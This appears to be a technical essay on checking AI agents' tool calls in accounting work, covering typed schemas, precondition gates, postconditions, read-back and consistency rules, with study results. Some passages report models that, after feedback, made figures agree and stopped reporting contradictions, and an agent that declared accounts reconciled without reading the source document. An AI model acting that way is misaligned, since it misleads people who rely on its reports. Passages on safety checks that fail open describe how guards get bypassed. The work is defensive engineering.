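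Benchek, Bennett and colleagues (2026), in *APEX-Accounting*, describe an agent that overlooked an error of this last sort. They gave AI agents bookkeeping tasks for invented companies. In one task, the records treated 23,500 dollars of contract lawyers' fees as an expense, when the fees belonged in an asset account for costs advanced to clients. The agent, running the model Muse-Spark-1.1, found that this account and its supporting ledger both had a balance of zero, and reported that they agreed and that the main ledger needed no adjustment. It had not opened the document stating which costs the firm could recover, and it took the zero balance as evidence that nothing was missing.

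### Language models as bookkeepers

In *Evaluating Financial Literacy of Large Language Models through Domain Specific Languages*, Figueroa, Grundmann and colleagues (2025) measured how many wrong entries a balance rule lets through. They asked five small language models to invent business events and record them in Beancount, a language for keeping accounts in text files. Beancount's compiler rejects entries that do not sum to zero or that use an unknown account. An expert then examined 300 samples.

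The models wrote no entry in 40% of the samples. The compiler rejected another 41% and accepted the remaining 19%. It rejected 123 of the 155 wrong entries, a coverage of 79%. Yet 32 of the 57 entries it accepted were wrong (10.67% of all samples), because the models wrote only 25 correct ones.

One accepted entry balanced but recorded 700 euros in cash "from the sale of non-current financial liabilities". A company cannot sell its own debts for cash in this way, and the entry actually records a new loan. The models had 7 or 8 billion parameters and are now out of date, so their error rates are weak evidence about current systems. A stronger model may write fewer such entries, but the compiler would still accept any it did write.

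*FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models on a longer task. It contains 710 records, each a bundle of invoices, bank statements, contracts and other documents from an invented business. In 480 of them the documents are consistent, and the model has to write the ledger entries, cite the documents behind each one and report the final balance sheet. The other 230 contain a deliberate contradiction, which the model should report instead of producing accounts.

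GPT-5, the best of six models, got the balance sheet exactly right in 46% of the 480 records. To find out where the others went wrong, Tumpati and colleagues used ordinary code to apply each model's entries to the opening balances, then compared the result with the correct balance sheet. DeepSeek Chat's entries produced the correct sheet in 47% of records, but the sheet it reported was correct in only 7%. For three other models, the gap between these two rates was 26 to 31 percentage points. These models often wrote entries with the right effect but added them up wrongly. A harness can eliminate this mistake by doing the addition itself.

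However, agreement between the entries and the reported balance sheet is weak evidence that they are correct. Grok-4.3 had a gap of only 4 points, partly because it submitted just 40% of the expected number of entries. Its balance sheets were fairly consistent with its entries, but both were incomplete.

Replaying the entries also does not check the documents behind them. Tumpati and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Flash on a smaller set of 143 records and found that, of the entries with the right accounts and amount, 52% cited the wrong documents. Telling the model more firmly to cite its sources lowered this by only 1.4 points. Removing the irrelevant documents lowered it by 26 points, which suggests that the model had trouble choosing between similar documents. A payment agent that records the right amount but cites the wrong invoice can mark the wrong invoice as paid.

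The ledger was tested as a runtime check on the same smaller set. The harness replayed the model's entries, compared the result with the model's reported balance sheet, and returned any differences, such as reported current assets of 48,500 where the replay gave 51,300. It did not reveal the correct answer. After one chance to revise, the share of balance sheets that were exact rose by 30 to 33 points for three models.

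But the same feedback made the models worse at reporting contradictory documents. Detection fell by 13 percentage points for Gemini 3 Flash, 17 for Qwen 3 235B and 52 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The set has only 23 contradictory records, so Gemini's drop is three records, which is not statistically significant, and Haiku's is twelve. Tumpati and colleagues explain that a model that initially misses the contradiction then receives a list of differences to remove, which steers it towards making the figures agree. A harness that computes the balance sheet directly from the entries would correct the addition without requiring the model to reconcile anything.

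## Typed tool interfaces

A typed tool interface declares which fields a tool call may contain and which values each field may take. The model sees this declaration when it writes the call, and the harness can check the finished call against it before anything runs.

### What a declaration can enforce

Designers usually write these declarations in JSON Schema, a language for describing data in JSON, which is a text format made of named fields. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the specification of a standard for connecting models to tools, requires such a schema for every tool's input. For a payment tool, the main rules work like this:

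| Rule | Keyword | A call it rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Required field | `required` | A payment with no amount |
| Type | `type` | The text "1,860" instead of a number |
| Enumeration | `enum` | The currency "euros" when the list has EUR, GBP and USD |
| Bound | `minimum`, `maximum` | 186,000 when the limit is 50,000 |
| Pattern | `pattern` | The date "3/4/26" when the tool expects the form 2026-04-03 |
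| No unknown fields | `additionalProperties: false` | A payment with an undeclared field `pay_date` |

JSON Schema accepts unknown fields by default, so it is easy to forget to forbid them. Suppose the payment tool has an optional field `execution_date` and pays immediately if that field is missing. The model tries to schedule a payment for three weeks from now but calls the field `pay_date`. If the tool accepts unknown fields, it ignores `pay_date` and sends the money today, which is a silent failure. Strict validation would reject the call and could name the offending field. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026), some agents made this kind of mistake when given the names and descriptions of tools but not their parameters. They wrote `duration` where a calendar tool expected `duration_minutes`.

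Forbidding unknown fields works only if the designer has declared every field the model may need. *Bug Report*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, describes a product search whose `filters` object allowed no unknown fields but also declared none. The user wanted NorthPeak products, but GPT-5.1 returned no filter because the schema had no field for brand. The call was valid, but a search without a filter covers every brand.

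A tool can also declare a schema for its results. Under the Model Context Protocol, the server that runs the tool must then return results that match the schema, and the program that called the tool should check them. In Wu's case of the invented platform crisis, a schema requiring a title and a date for every news item would probably have rejected the web server's error page before a model could write about it.

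### Rejecting bad calls or preventing them

The harness can reject a call that breaks the schema, or the model's provider can prevent the model from writing one. A model generates text in small pieces called tokens, and the provider's software can exclude any token that would break the schema. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* describes a setting that guarantees valid tool inputs this way, and OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) announced a similar one.

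Preventing malformed calls avoids retries but also removes a warning sign. If an invoice is in Swiss francs and the schema allows only EUR, GBP and USD, an unconstrained model may write CHF, and the harness rejects the call. A constrained model that makes the call has to choose one of the three wrong currencies. The designer can avoid this by adding the value "other" and having the harness send those invoices to a person.

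Providers also support only part of JSON Schema. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) tested how well six models extracted data from 35 long or complex documents. When the schema was part of the prompt, 51% of the outputs were valid. When the providers enforced the schema, only 37% were, partly because all three providers rejected the schema for résumés. A rejected schema at least produces a visible error. In any case, the Model Context Protocol requires servers to validate all tool inputs.

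### Types that carry meaning

A supplier number and a customer number may both be six digits with a valid Luhn digit. If both fields have the type "text", nothing stops the model from passing one for the other. In ordinary code, a programmer can define `SupplierId` and `CustomerId` as separate types, and a type checker then rejects code that mixes them. JSON has no such types, so the value itself has to show the difference, as in `SUP-630921` and `CUS-630921`. A pattern on each field can then require the right prefix.

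The prefix check helps only if the model copies the prefix from the record. If the provider forces the output to match the pattern, the output will begin with `SUP-` whichever record the model is copying from, so the prefix is no longer evidence of which record it used.

Amounts of money have a similar problem, because 1,860 is ambiguous without a currency. If the currency is a separate optional field, a missing value may silently default to euros. A type that holds both the number and the currency makes the omission visible and lets the harness refuse to add dollars to euros. For time, the field name `duration_minutes` helps, but only by indicating which unit the model should use.

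A stronger method is to have the harness issue the identifiers. When the model searches the register for a supplier, the harness returns each match with a random handle such as `s_7f3a91c4` and stores which record it stands for. The payment tool accepts only handles from this search. The Model Context Protocol recommends handles for a related purpose, tracking things like shopping baskets between calls. It says they should be opaque, since a visible structure encourages guessing, and that an unknown or expired handle should return an error.

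Handles catch invented identifiers far more reliably than check digits, which miss about one in ten. Eight random hexadecimal characters give about 4.3 billion possible handles, so if the search returned two suppliers, a random guess has about a 1 in 2 billion chance of matching either. The model can still choose the wrong supplier from those two.

### A payment tool, line by line

A loose payment tool might look like this:

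```
pay
  recipient   text
  amount      text
  currency    text, optional (default EUR)
  note        text, optional
  unknown fields: ignored
```

A strict version replaces every line:

```
pay_invoice
  supplier    handle returned by find_supplier
  amount      number above 0 and at most 50,000
  currency    EUR, GBP, USD or other
  invoice     handle returned by list_approved_invoices
  unknown fields: rejected; all four fields required
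```

| Change | Effect on the five errors |
|---|---|
| `amount` becomes a bounded number | Stops (a), the total as text. Accepts 1,680 in (b) and 1,740 in (e). |
| `currency` becomes a required choice | Stops none of the five, but a missing currency no longer turns into euros. |
| `recipient` becomes a supplier handle | Stops (d), the wrong supplier, only if the search did not return that company. |
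| `note` becomes an invoice handle | Does not stop (c), the double payment, but makes it recognisable. |
| Unknown fields are rejected | Stops none of the five, but catches misnamed fields such as `pay_date`. |

Only error (a) is certain to be rejected, and even then the model may retry with 1.86, which is a valid number. The second payment in (c) has exactly the same form as the first, so no schema can accept one and reject the other. With the loose tool, two payments of 1,860 to one supplier might have been for two invoices. Both calls to the strict tool contain the same invoice handle, so a precondition that looks up earlier payments can reject the second.

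The designer can also delete the supplier, amount and currency fields. The model then passes only the invoice handle, and the harness takes the rest from the approved record. This prevents the model from miscopying 1,860 when it writes the payment call. But if the model misread the figure when it created the record, the tool will still pay the wrong amount.

### Malformed, unrunnable and wrong calls

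*Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents* distinguishes three ways for a call to fail. A malformed call breaks the schema, such as a payment with its amount as text. An unrunnable call fits the schema but fails when the tool tries to run it, perhaps because the supplier is no longer in the register. A wrong call runs normally but does not serve the task, such as a payment to the wrong supplier. Malformed and unrunnable calls can be detected from the tool's error messages, provided that it reports them, but a wrong call fails silently.

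In *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents*, Sigdel and Baral (2026) tested whether schemas reduce these failures. They wrote one set of rules for each tool and gave it to a model as either prose or JSON Schema, so both versions contained the same information. The model then had to diagnose software faults from logs, settings and code within 3, 5, 8 or 12 steps.

| Average number per run | Prose | Schema |
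|---|---|---|
| Malformed calls | 5.39 | 3.72 |
| Unrunnable calls | 0.54 | 0.00 |
| Wrong calls | 0.93 | 3.03 |

Schemas reduced malformed calls by about a third, while wrong calls more than tripled. Only a well-formed call can count as wrong, so this increase doesn't mean that schemas made the model's decisions worse. The three rows add up to about 6.9 bad calls with prose and 6.8 with schemas, and the average limit was seven steps. Almost every step failed either way, and schemas mostly changed the type of failure.

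The study is a weak test of typed interfaces for current agents. It used only one model, a version of Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, which is far less capable than current leading models. The model solved none of the eight tasks under any condition, so the results can't show whether schemas help an agent finish its work. A third version with more detailed error messages gave the same averages as the plain schema, but a model this small may have been unable to use the extra detail.

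Gurram measured how much damage one wrong tool call can do. He intercepted an agent's first call and replaced one value with another valid one, such as Manchester for London, then compared the final answer with that of an unaltered run. Over 1,085 pairs of runs with seven models, the share of wrong answers rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. In pairs where every call in the altered run passed validation, it rose by 44.7 percentage points. The models were mostly from 2024 and 2025, and the high starting rate is partly due to a harness that hid the parameters from them.

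### Valid records with wrong values

Schemas also govern the records that a model extracts from documents, which is the invoice agent's first step. Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026), in *The Structured Output Benchmark*, gave 21 models a text, a question and a schema, and compared every value in the answer with a checked solution. On 5,000 text records, the models whose outputs fitted the schema more than 97% of the time still got 17 to 25% of the values wrong. (The paper's discussion says 17 to 31%, but in its results the 31% belongs to a model with 85.8% compliance.)

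One record described a product for people aged "15 to 35 years", but a model returned "25 to 35". Not every mismatch is this serious, because the scoring requires an exact match and counts "United States" as wrong where the solution has "American". Giving credit for shared words raises GPT-5.4's score from 82.5% to 88.7%. The scoring also gives zero to every value in an output that breaks the schema, but that affected GPT-5.4 in only about one case in a thousand.

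The tests on scanned documents and other PDFs are closer to the invoice agent's task. Singh and colleagues converted 209 of these files to text before giving them to the models. The most accurate model, Gemma-4-31B, produced valid output 99.5% of the time but got 67.2% of the values right. In a smaller test on meeting transcripts, enforcing the schema during generation changed the accuracy of three models by −0.7 to +3.3 points.

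In *Schema-Validated LLM Workflows*, Shapiro, Al-Khatib and colleagues (2026) compared whether outputs passed a schema with whether they were correct, in five kinds of office work. They ran GPT-4o mini 5,400 times across six software setups, scored each result with ordinary code, and flagged any result that scored below 0.99.

| Task | Accepted by the schema | Flagged among these | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
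| Extracting fields from invoices and complaints | 1,194 | 642 | 54% |
| Answering questions about company policy | 609 | 370 | 61% |
| Routing support requests | 551 | 175 | 32% |
| Writing database queries | 600 | 94 | 16% |
| Summarising reports | 737 | 9 | 1% |

A single wrong field can get a record flagged, so a 54% flag rate is possible even when most fields are correct. With PydanticAI, a library that checks outputs against declared types, every extracted record passed the schema and about 92% of fields were correct on average, but one wrong field is enough to misdirect a payment. Nobody has yet confirmed the flags by hand, and the rate for summaries may be low partly because code is bad at finding errors in prose.

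### Moving errors from form to content

These results support the objection that strict types only move errors from form to content. A malformed call fails visibly, but if the schema makes the model produce a valid call without making it choose better, the failure becomes silent.

In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) tested three models with at most 1.7 billion parameters and found that, overall, enforcing a schema replaced invalid answers with valid but wrong ones. When the prompt only asked for JSON, 38.5% of the answers were invalid and 49.5% were valid but wrong. When the software enforced a schema during generation, all the answers were valid, but 88.9% were wrong. The share that was both valid and right barely changed, from 12% to 11%.

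In a second test, enforcement also created new errors. A model with 1.5 billion parameters turned 200 requests into calendar entries. Every entry was valid with or without enforcement, but enforcement reduced the share of correct entries from 91.5% to 48%. One request for a 30-minute meeting produced a 180-minute entry. Ray recommends letting small models work out the answer freely, then converting it to the required form. It is unclear how far the problem extends to large models, though GPT-5's accuracy on loan contracts in Ferguson and colleagues' test fell from 86.9% to 70% when OpenAI's software enforced the schema.

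Even so, typed errors are easier to write rules against. All 104 wrong entries in Ray's calendar test with enforcement had the wrong duration, and the requests stated the duration as a number of minutes. Because the schema put the duration in its own numeric field, a line of ordinary code could have compared it with the request and rejected all 104. The same rule would miss some errors in real requests, which people phrase less uniformly, but with a free-text entry the code would first have to identify the duration in the text.

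The same applies to error (b). A program cannot safely add or compare the gross total while it is the text "1,680". Once the total is a number with a currency, the harness can apply the sum rule, although this takes ordinary code because JSON Schema has no keyword for adding two fields. Ferguson and colleagues use schemas that can also specify how to compare each field with a known answer, for example exactly for an identifier or within 0.1% for an amount. They use this to score models, but a harness could compare an invoice with its purchase order in the same way.

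## Preconditions and postconditions around tool calls

Stopping the second payment in error (c) takes a gate, which is a precondition check in the harness that can block a tool call before it changes anything. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, define it as a function:

```
g(tool name, arguments, current state)  →  allow or reject
```

The state is whatever the harness can read, such as the ledger or the supplier register. The function doesn't call a model or change any data, so the same tool call in the same state always gets the same result. If the gate rejects a call, the harness doesn't run the tool. It returns the reason to the model, which can then try something else.

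### Gates for paying an invoice

Suppose the company pays only for goods it has ordered. The purchase order behind the example invoice names supplier 630921 and a total of 1,860. Three gates protect the payment tool:

```
before pay_invoice(supplier, amount, currency, invoice):
    order := the purchase order linked to the invoice
    reject if supplier is not order.supplier
    reject if amount is more than order.total
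    reject if invoice.status is not "unpaid"
    otherwise allow
```

In error (d), the model passes the handle of the other company with a similar name. The order lists 630921, so the first gate rejects the call. The gate can miss this error if the model also matches the invoice to an order, since it may pick one placed with the wrong company, and the handle would then match the order. It is safer to have ordinary code find the order number in the invoice's text.

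For error (c), the outcome depends on when the harness changes the invoice's status:

| Event | Status changes when the bank confirms | Status changes before sending |
|---|---|---|
| First call arrives | unpaid: allow | unpaid: allow |
| Harness sends the payment | unpaid | pending |
| Second call arrives | unpaid: **allow** | pending: reject |

The second call happened because the bank was slow to confirm the first, so a gate that changes the invoice's status only after confirmation misses this error. The harness also has to read and change the status in one atomic step. Otherwise, if two calls arrive together, it can read the invoice as unpaid for both.

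The amount gate accepts errors (b) and (e), because 1,680 and 1,740 are both below 1,860. Requiring the exact total would catch them, but it would also reject a genuine invoice for part of an order.

### Tools that accept forbidden calls

Reddy and colleagues tested gates on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers. The agent receives the airline's policy as text, but the tools do not enforce it. The cancellation tool, for example, may check only that the booking exists, so it also cancels bookings that the policy forbids the agent to cancel. With GPT-4o mini as the agent, 78% of the failures were silent, meaning that the final database was wrong and no tool had raised an error.

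Reddy and colleagues wrote four gates. One checks whether a booking is eligible for cancellation, one checks baggage charges, one blocks changes to the number of passengers, and one requires the agent to read a record before writing to it. Over 50 tasks with five runs each, the gates raised the success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%, and the share of tasks the agent solved in all five runs from 8% to 26%. With 15 new random seeds per task, the success rate rose from 30.8% to 43.1%.

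Most of the gain came from the 26 tasks in which a gate rejected at least one call, where the success rate rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24 tasks, it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, which may be due to chance.

Reddy and colleagues then audited each gate, including a fifth they had left out of the final set. They counted a rejection as correct if the benchmark's reference solution also avoided that write. Precision is the share of rejections that were correct. The last column shows how the success rate changed when they removed that gate from the set of five.

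| Gate | Rejections | Correct | Precision | Effect of removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation eligibility | 161 | 161 | 100% | −2 points |
| Read before write | 90 | 70 | 78% | +3 |
| Baggage allowance | 42 | 2 | 5% | +3 |
| Basic economy fares (left out) | 18 | 15 | 83% | +6 |
| Passenger count | 9 | 9 | 100% | +4 |

Only the cancellation gate was clearly worth keeping. The baggage gate was wrong in 40 of 42 cases, although it also came from the written policy and returned the same result every time. The passenger gate was never wrong, but the success rate was higher without it. That difference may be noise, but blocking a forbidden call also doesn't complete the task. In one task, the agent repeatedly triggered the same rejection and failed all five runs.

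The cancellation gate worked best on a task in which a customer gave false information to get a forbidden cancellation. Runs with the gate handled this task correctly 16 times out of 16, and runs without it did so at most once in 16. The gate reads the booking, so what the customer says doesn't affect it.

Gates added little where the tools already enforced their own rules. On eight retail tasks, the success rate fell from 62.5% to 57.8% with gates, though the difference may be due to chance. Much of the drop came from a faulty gate that blocked corrected calls that the tool would have accepted. On another benchmark, a gate that checked for nonexistent tools or arguments never fired in 200 tasks.

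The result for a stronger model is tentative. GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, but Reddy and colleagues did not repeat the test, and the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points. The gates rejected calls in 43 of the 250 runs, so this model also attempted forbidden writes. The results for both models are less certain because Reddy and colleagues developed and tested the gates on the same tasks, and because the rejection messages, which tell the agent what was wrong, may account for part of the gain.

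### Showing the state or enforcing it

A designer might hope to avoid gates by simply telling the model which invoices it has paid. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, tested this with simulated purchasing projects. The user sometimes mentioned a finished step again, and the agent had to recognise that it shouldn't repeat it. The table shows how often Qwen3-235B, running without step-by-step reasoning, got a whole project right:

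| What the model received | Projects without error |
|---|---|
| The conversation only | 38% |
| An exact checklist of finished steps | 55% |
| An instruction each turn, such as "already done" | 84% |
| The same instruction, plus a gate that refuses wrong steps | 98% |

In one run, the model made error (c) despite having the correct information. It wrote that the checklist already marked a step as done, then booked that step again in the same reply. When the model reasoned before each reply, the differences shrank, and the last two rows no longer differed significantly.

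Zhang and colleagues also built a gate from τ²-bench's airline policy, which gives an independent check on Reddy and colleagues' result. With the gate, the same model's success rate rose from 39% to 54%. A 35-billion-parameter model rarely broke the policy, so the gate had little to block and the success rate did not change.

### Rules that the harness can decide

A gate can enforce a rule only if the harness can determine from state it can read whether the rule holds. For example, the harness can check that an invoice is unpaid, but it can't check that a customer has agreed to a price if the agreement exists only as a sentence in a conversation.

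*PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) found that 29 of the 43 requirements in the airline policy depend on the conversation or on earlier lookups. It also proved that a gate that receives only the pending call must sometimes be wrong if the same call is permitted after one history and forbidden after another.

Their proof also gives the size of the loss. Let p be the probability that call A is permitted, given the full history. The gate outputs a score between 0 and 1, and its penalty is the squared distance from the truth, which is 1 for a permitted call and 0 for a forbidden one. The lowest average penalty for a gate that receives only A is:

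```
E[ p(1 − p) ]  +  E[ Var(p | A) ]
```

The first term remains even for a gate with the full history. The second is the error added by leaving the history out. Suppose customers have confirmed half of a set of identical bookings. Then p is 1 for half of them and 0 for the rest, so the first term is 0 and the second is 1/4. The best gate without the history outputs 1/2 every time, and more computation can't improve it.

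Kang and colleagues compared two kinds of guard. ToolGuard uses generated code that has no access to the conversation, and PolicyGuard is a second model that reads all of it. The figures show the share of airline tasks that each agent solved in all four attempts:

| Agent | No guard | ToolGuard | PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 46% | 52% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 78% |
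| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 60% |

ToolGuard blocked 71% to 79% of the calls that would have changed data, including many legitimate ones, and two of the three agents did worse with it. PolicyGuard improved all three, although some of the individual gains may be due to chance. But it relies on a model's judgment instead of a fixed rule, and in these tests the guard used the same model as the agent, so the two may make the same errors.

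The designer can often record information from a conversation as state that the program can check. If the customer confirms by pressing a button, the program can store the invoice, the amount and the time, and a gate can then look for that entry. Similarly, the harness can look up a warehouse receipt to check that the goods have arrived.

Replaying old runs can reveal a gate that reads the wrong state. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a system that turns written policies into gates, which can refuse tool calls, and tests them on calls from runs that completed their task. One telecom gate refused 47 of 49 payment requests, and the system flagged it. The same condition attached to a different tool refused none of 44 calls. The system did not flag an airline gate that required confirmation before a booking, although it refused 5 of 6 calls.

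### Checking what a tool returned

The simplest postcondition requires a non-empty result. If a supplier search reports success but returns an empty list, the model may continue with an invented supplier number. The postcondition stops the pipeline before that can happen.

Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ToolGate*, gave every tool a contract in Hoare's form. Their harness keeps a store of verified facts. It runs a tool only if the precondition holds for those facts, and adds the result to the store only if the postcondition holds. On MCP-Universe, a benchmark with real online tools, the contracts rejected 29.4% of all calls:

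| Reason for rejection | Share of all calls |
|---|---|
| **Preconditions** | **17.6%** |
| Invented value, such as a file ID | 8.4% |
| Wrong schema or format | 5.1% |
| Missing earlier step or permission | 4.1% |
| **Postconditions** | **11.8%** |
| Empty result | 6.3% |
| Result does not fit the request | 3.7% |
| Inconsistent change of state | 1.8% |

If identifiers are ordinary numbers instead of handles, the harness can catch many invented or miscopied ones by checking that each one appeared in an earlier tool reply. Like handles, this check doesn't catch error (d) if the search returned both companies.

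Liu and colleagues also tested GPT-5.2 with parts of the contracts removed. Its average success on three groups of tasks was 57.0% with full contracts, 52.5% without preconditions, 46.2% without postconditions and 37.6% without either. Postconditions may matter more because many tools already reject invalid calls, whereas an empty result with a success code raises no error.

The breakdown counts rejections without separating correct ones from false alarms, and one of Liu and colleagues' examples looks like a false alarm. A user asks about the weather in New York, and the tool returns 72 degrees and sunny. The postcondition rejects this because the humidity is missing, and the harness calls another weather service. Retrying a lookup this way adds only one call, but retrying a payment with another service could send the money twice.

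An empty result can also be the right answer. A gate that searches for earlier payments of an invoice should allow the payment if it finds none. But if the payment database is unreachable and the code turns that failure into an empty list, the gate allows a second payment. Song (2026), in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, therefore gives each lookup one of four statuses: a value, an empty match, a lookup error or stale data. The harness must never convert an error into an empty match. An empty match proves absence only if the source is complete, so searching only one of a company's two bank accounts cannot establish that an invoice is unpaid.

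### Reading a written record back

A tool's reply may not show what happened. A bank may execute a payment but the confirmation may get lost, or a database may save only part of a record and report success. Instead of relying on the reply, the harness can read the record back and compare it with the intended contents.

Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, use this postcondition for recording an invoice:

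```
row exists  and  row.invoice_id = invoice_id  and  row.amount = amount
```

A check that tests only whether the row exists would accept a row with no amount. When the reply to a call is unclear, the harness waits, reads the record and marks the call as "true" (it worked), "false" (the harness may repeat it) or "unknown" (the harness should wait and read the record again).

Tests of the method used a simulator that injected faults into two tasks: recording an invoice and activating a customer account. Each figure comes from 25 runs with Gemini Flash-Lite.

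| Runs with duplicate actions | Few faults | Medium | Many faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice, blind retry | 32% | 52% | 76% |
| Invoice, read-back | 0% | 16% | 20% |
| Customer, blind retry | 20% | 44% | 72% |
| Customer, read-back | 0% | 16% | 20% |

Four of the six reductions are statistically significant. But the comparison is biased towards the new method, because the blind agent was instructed to retry without checking and to omit idempotency keys. An idempotency key is a label that lets the receiving system recognise a repeated request and execute it only once. The read-back version used these keys, so some of the improvement may come from them.

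In a separate test on the customer task, blind retrying succeeded in about 58% of runs and produced duplicates in 42%. Reading back and never retrying succeeded in 80% and produced duplicates in 20%, while reading back and retrying when the record was missing succeeded in 72% and produced duplicates in 28%. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues regard the last two results as comparable. A retry after read-back can still duplicate an action if the harness reads a copy of the database that hasn't received the update yet, because the verdict is then "false" for a call that worked.

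This matters for error (c), because a slow bank may also be slow to list the payment. An idempotency key helps if the bank supports it and the key stays the same across retries. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues calculate theirs from the agent, the action, its content and a time interval, so a retry in a later interval gets a new key. The invoice handle is a safer basis for the key when the company should pay an invoice only once.

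Reading a value back after a write shows whether it was stored correctly, but not whether the value itself was correct. In error (b), the harness sends the wrong figure, 1,680, to the ledger and reads 1,680 back, so the check passes.

### Checks that are present but inadequate

The checks in existing agents are often weaker than their number suggests. Weng and colleagues measured this by working out what each model call needed without looking at the checks it already had. They divided the work between four AI agents:

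1. One read the code around a model call and described what the call had to achieve, leaving out existing checks and formats.
2. Another received only this description and derived the conditions needed to prevent failures. It had to justify each condition with a failure that could occur without it.
3. Another received only the code and listed the conditions that it enforced.
4. The last compared the two lists.

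This separation matters because someone who reads the code first tends to overlook what it omits. Human reviewers made 17,428 judgments on the results.

At 82% of the 496 call sites, ordinary code checked something both before and after the model call. Yet 63% of the 2,699 expected conditions were unmet, and among postconditions the share was 72%. Only 5.3% of sites met their whole contract, but that measure is strict. If a site had four conditions, each met independently 37% of the time, it would meet all four less than 2% of the time. The expected contracts are also reconstructions, and another analyst might have required less. Even allowing for that, the median site met only a third of its conditions, which is low.

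The commonest gaps were these:

| Gap | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs to the call not checked | 330 | Continue sends a prompt without checking it |
| Content of the reply not checked | 253 | AgenticSeek keeps a summary even if it is empty |
| Format only partly checked | 249 | STORM writes an empty section into an article |
| Task not fully stated in the prompt | 242 | CodeWhale does not tell its router that the request is data |
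| Failed check treated as a pass | 146 | Gemini CLI allows a call when its policy check fails |
| Proposed action not checked | 138 | Goose accepts tools that it never offered |
| Check covers only some paths | 101 | SWE-agent limits replies to one action in only one of its parsers |

In most cases the program checked the property, but only for some values or on some paths. The number of checks is therefore a poor measure of coverage, which depends on which outputs each check accepts. STORM, an agent that writes encyclopedia-style articles, asks a model whether a topic is appropriate and tells it to start its answer with "Yes" or "No". The code rejects the topic only if the reply starts with "No", so it approves the topic if the model answers with a lower-case "no" or refuses to answer.

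Gemini CLI, a coding agent, has an optional check that asks a model whether a tool call complies with a security policy. Five of the check's six return paths allow the call, including those for an empty reply, an unreadable reply and a failed request. Reddy and colleagues' harness also allowed the call when a gate crashed, so that a bug would not block legitimate calls. A payment gate should instead reject the call if it cannot read the payment records.

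A correct verdict is also useless if no code acts on it. In Skyvern, a browser agent, the policy check denied a forbidden click in every test, but the code that carries out clicks never read the verdict.

Weng and colleagues triggered 38 security weaknesses caused by missing conditions, then added code to enforce those conditions. The added code blocked the original attack in all 38 cases but fully fixed only 23 of the weaknesses. Some of the other 15 required a judgment about meaning that can't be reduced to a fixed pattern in code.

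## Consistency rules between fields

A cross-field rule relates two or more fields of one record. For example, the items on an invoice must add up to the net total. National statistical offices have long used such rules to find impossible answers, such as a married ten-year-old, among millions of census forms, because they cannot revisit every household. *Simultaneous Edit-Imputation for Continuous Microdata* (Kim, Cox and colleagues, 2014) cites an estimate that national agencies spend 40% of their business-survey budgets on finding and replacing faulty values.

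### Forbidden combinations and derived rules

Fellegi and Holt set out the standard method in 1976, in a paper that United Nations' *Statistical Data Editing* (1994) reprints in full. They write every rule, which statisticians call an edit, as a combination of values that must not occur. One of their examples has three fields: age, marital status and relationship to the head of the household. It starts with two rules:

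```
Rule 1   under 15  and  married, divorced, widowed or separated   → error
Rule 2   not currently married  and  spouse of the head           → error
```

Suppose a form describes someone who is under 15, married and the spouse of the head. It breaks rule 1 but not rule 2. Marital status looks like the field to change, but no value works:

| Marital status | Rule 1 | Rule 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Married | broken | satisfied |
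| Single | satisfied | broken |
| Divorced, widowed or separated | broken | broken |

This is because the two rules imply another one. By rule 1, anyone under 15 must be single, and by rule 2, a single person cannot be the head's spouse. Together they give:

```
Rule 3   under 15  and  spouse of the head   → error
```

The form breaks rules 1 and 3, and age appears in both, so changing the age to 15 or over repairs it. More generally, Fellegi and Holt proved that once a program has derived the rules that follow from the original ones, any set of fields that includes at least one field from every broken rule can be given values that satisfy all the rules.

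Fellegi and Holt choose the smallest such set, which keeps as much of the original data as possible. If errors are rare, the smallest set is also more likely to contain the real errors. For example, if each field is wrong one time in a hundred, independently of the others, an error in field A alone is 99 times as likely as errors in both A and B. *The application of a systematic method of automatic edit and imputation* (1978) describes Canada's use of the method for its 1976 census.

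The example invoice has three rules: the items add up to the net total, the tax is 20% of the net total, and the net total plus tax equals the gross total. Error (b), a gross total of 1,680, breaks only the last rule. Changing the net total or the tax to fix it would break another rule, so if only one field is wrong, it must be the gross total, and its correct value is the net total plus the tax. If the last rule were the only one, the error could be in any of its three fields.

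### When the smallest change is wrong

This reasoning can fail in a variation on error (e). The model again misreads 1,200 as 1,100 and calculates the net total and tax from the misread figure, but copies the gross total from the page.

| | Invoice | Record | After the smallest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First item | 1,200 | 1,100 | 1,100 |
| Second item | 350 | 350 | 350 |
| Net total | 1,550 | 1,450 | 1,450 |
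| Tax | 310 | 290 | 290 |
| Gross total | 1,860 | 1,860 | **1,740** |

The record breaks only one rule, but correcting it means changing three fields, because a single misreading caused all three errors. The smallest repair changes only the gross total. This replaces the only correct total with a wrong one and produces error (e), which satisfies every arithmetic rule. Choosing the smallest repair fails here because the errors are not independent.

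Sometimes two repairs are equally small. Kim and colleagues give the example of a form describing a pregnant man aged 40. Changing either the sex or the pregnancy status makes the form consistent, and the rules give no basis for choosing between them. Kim and colleagues think the pregnancy status is more likely to be wrong, given the age, but that judgment comes from knowledge about the population.

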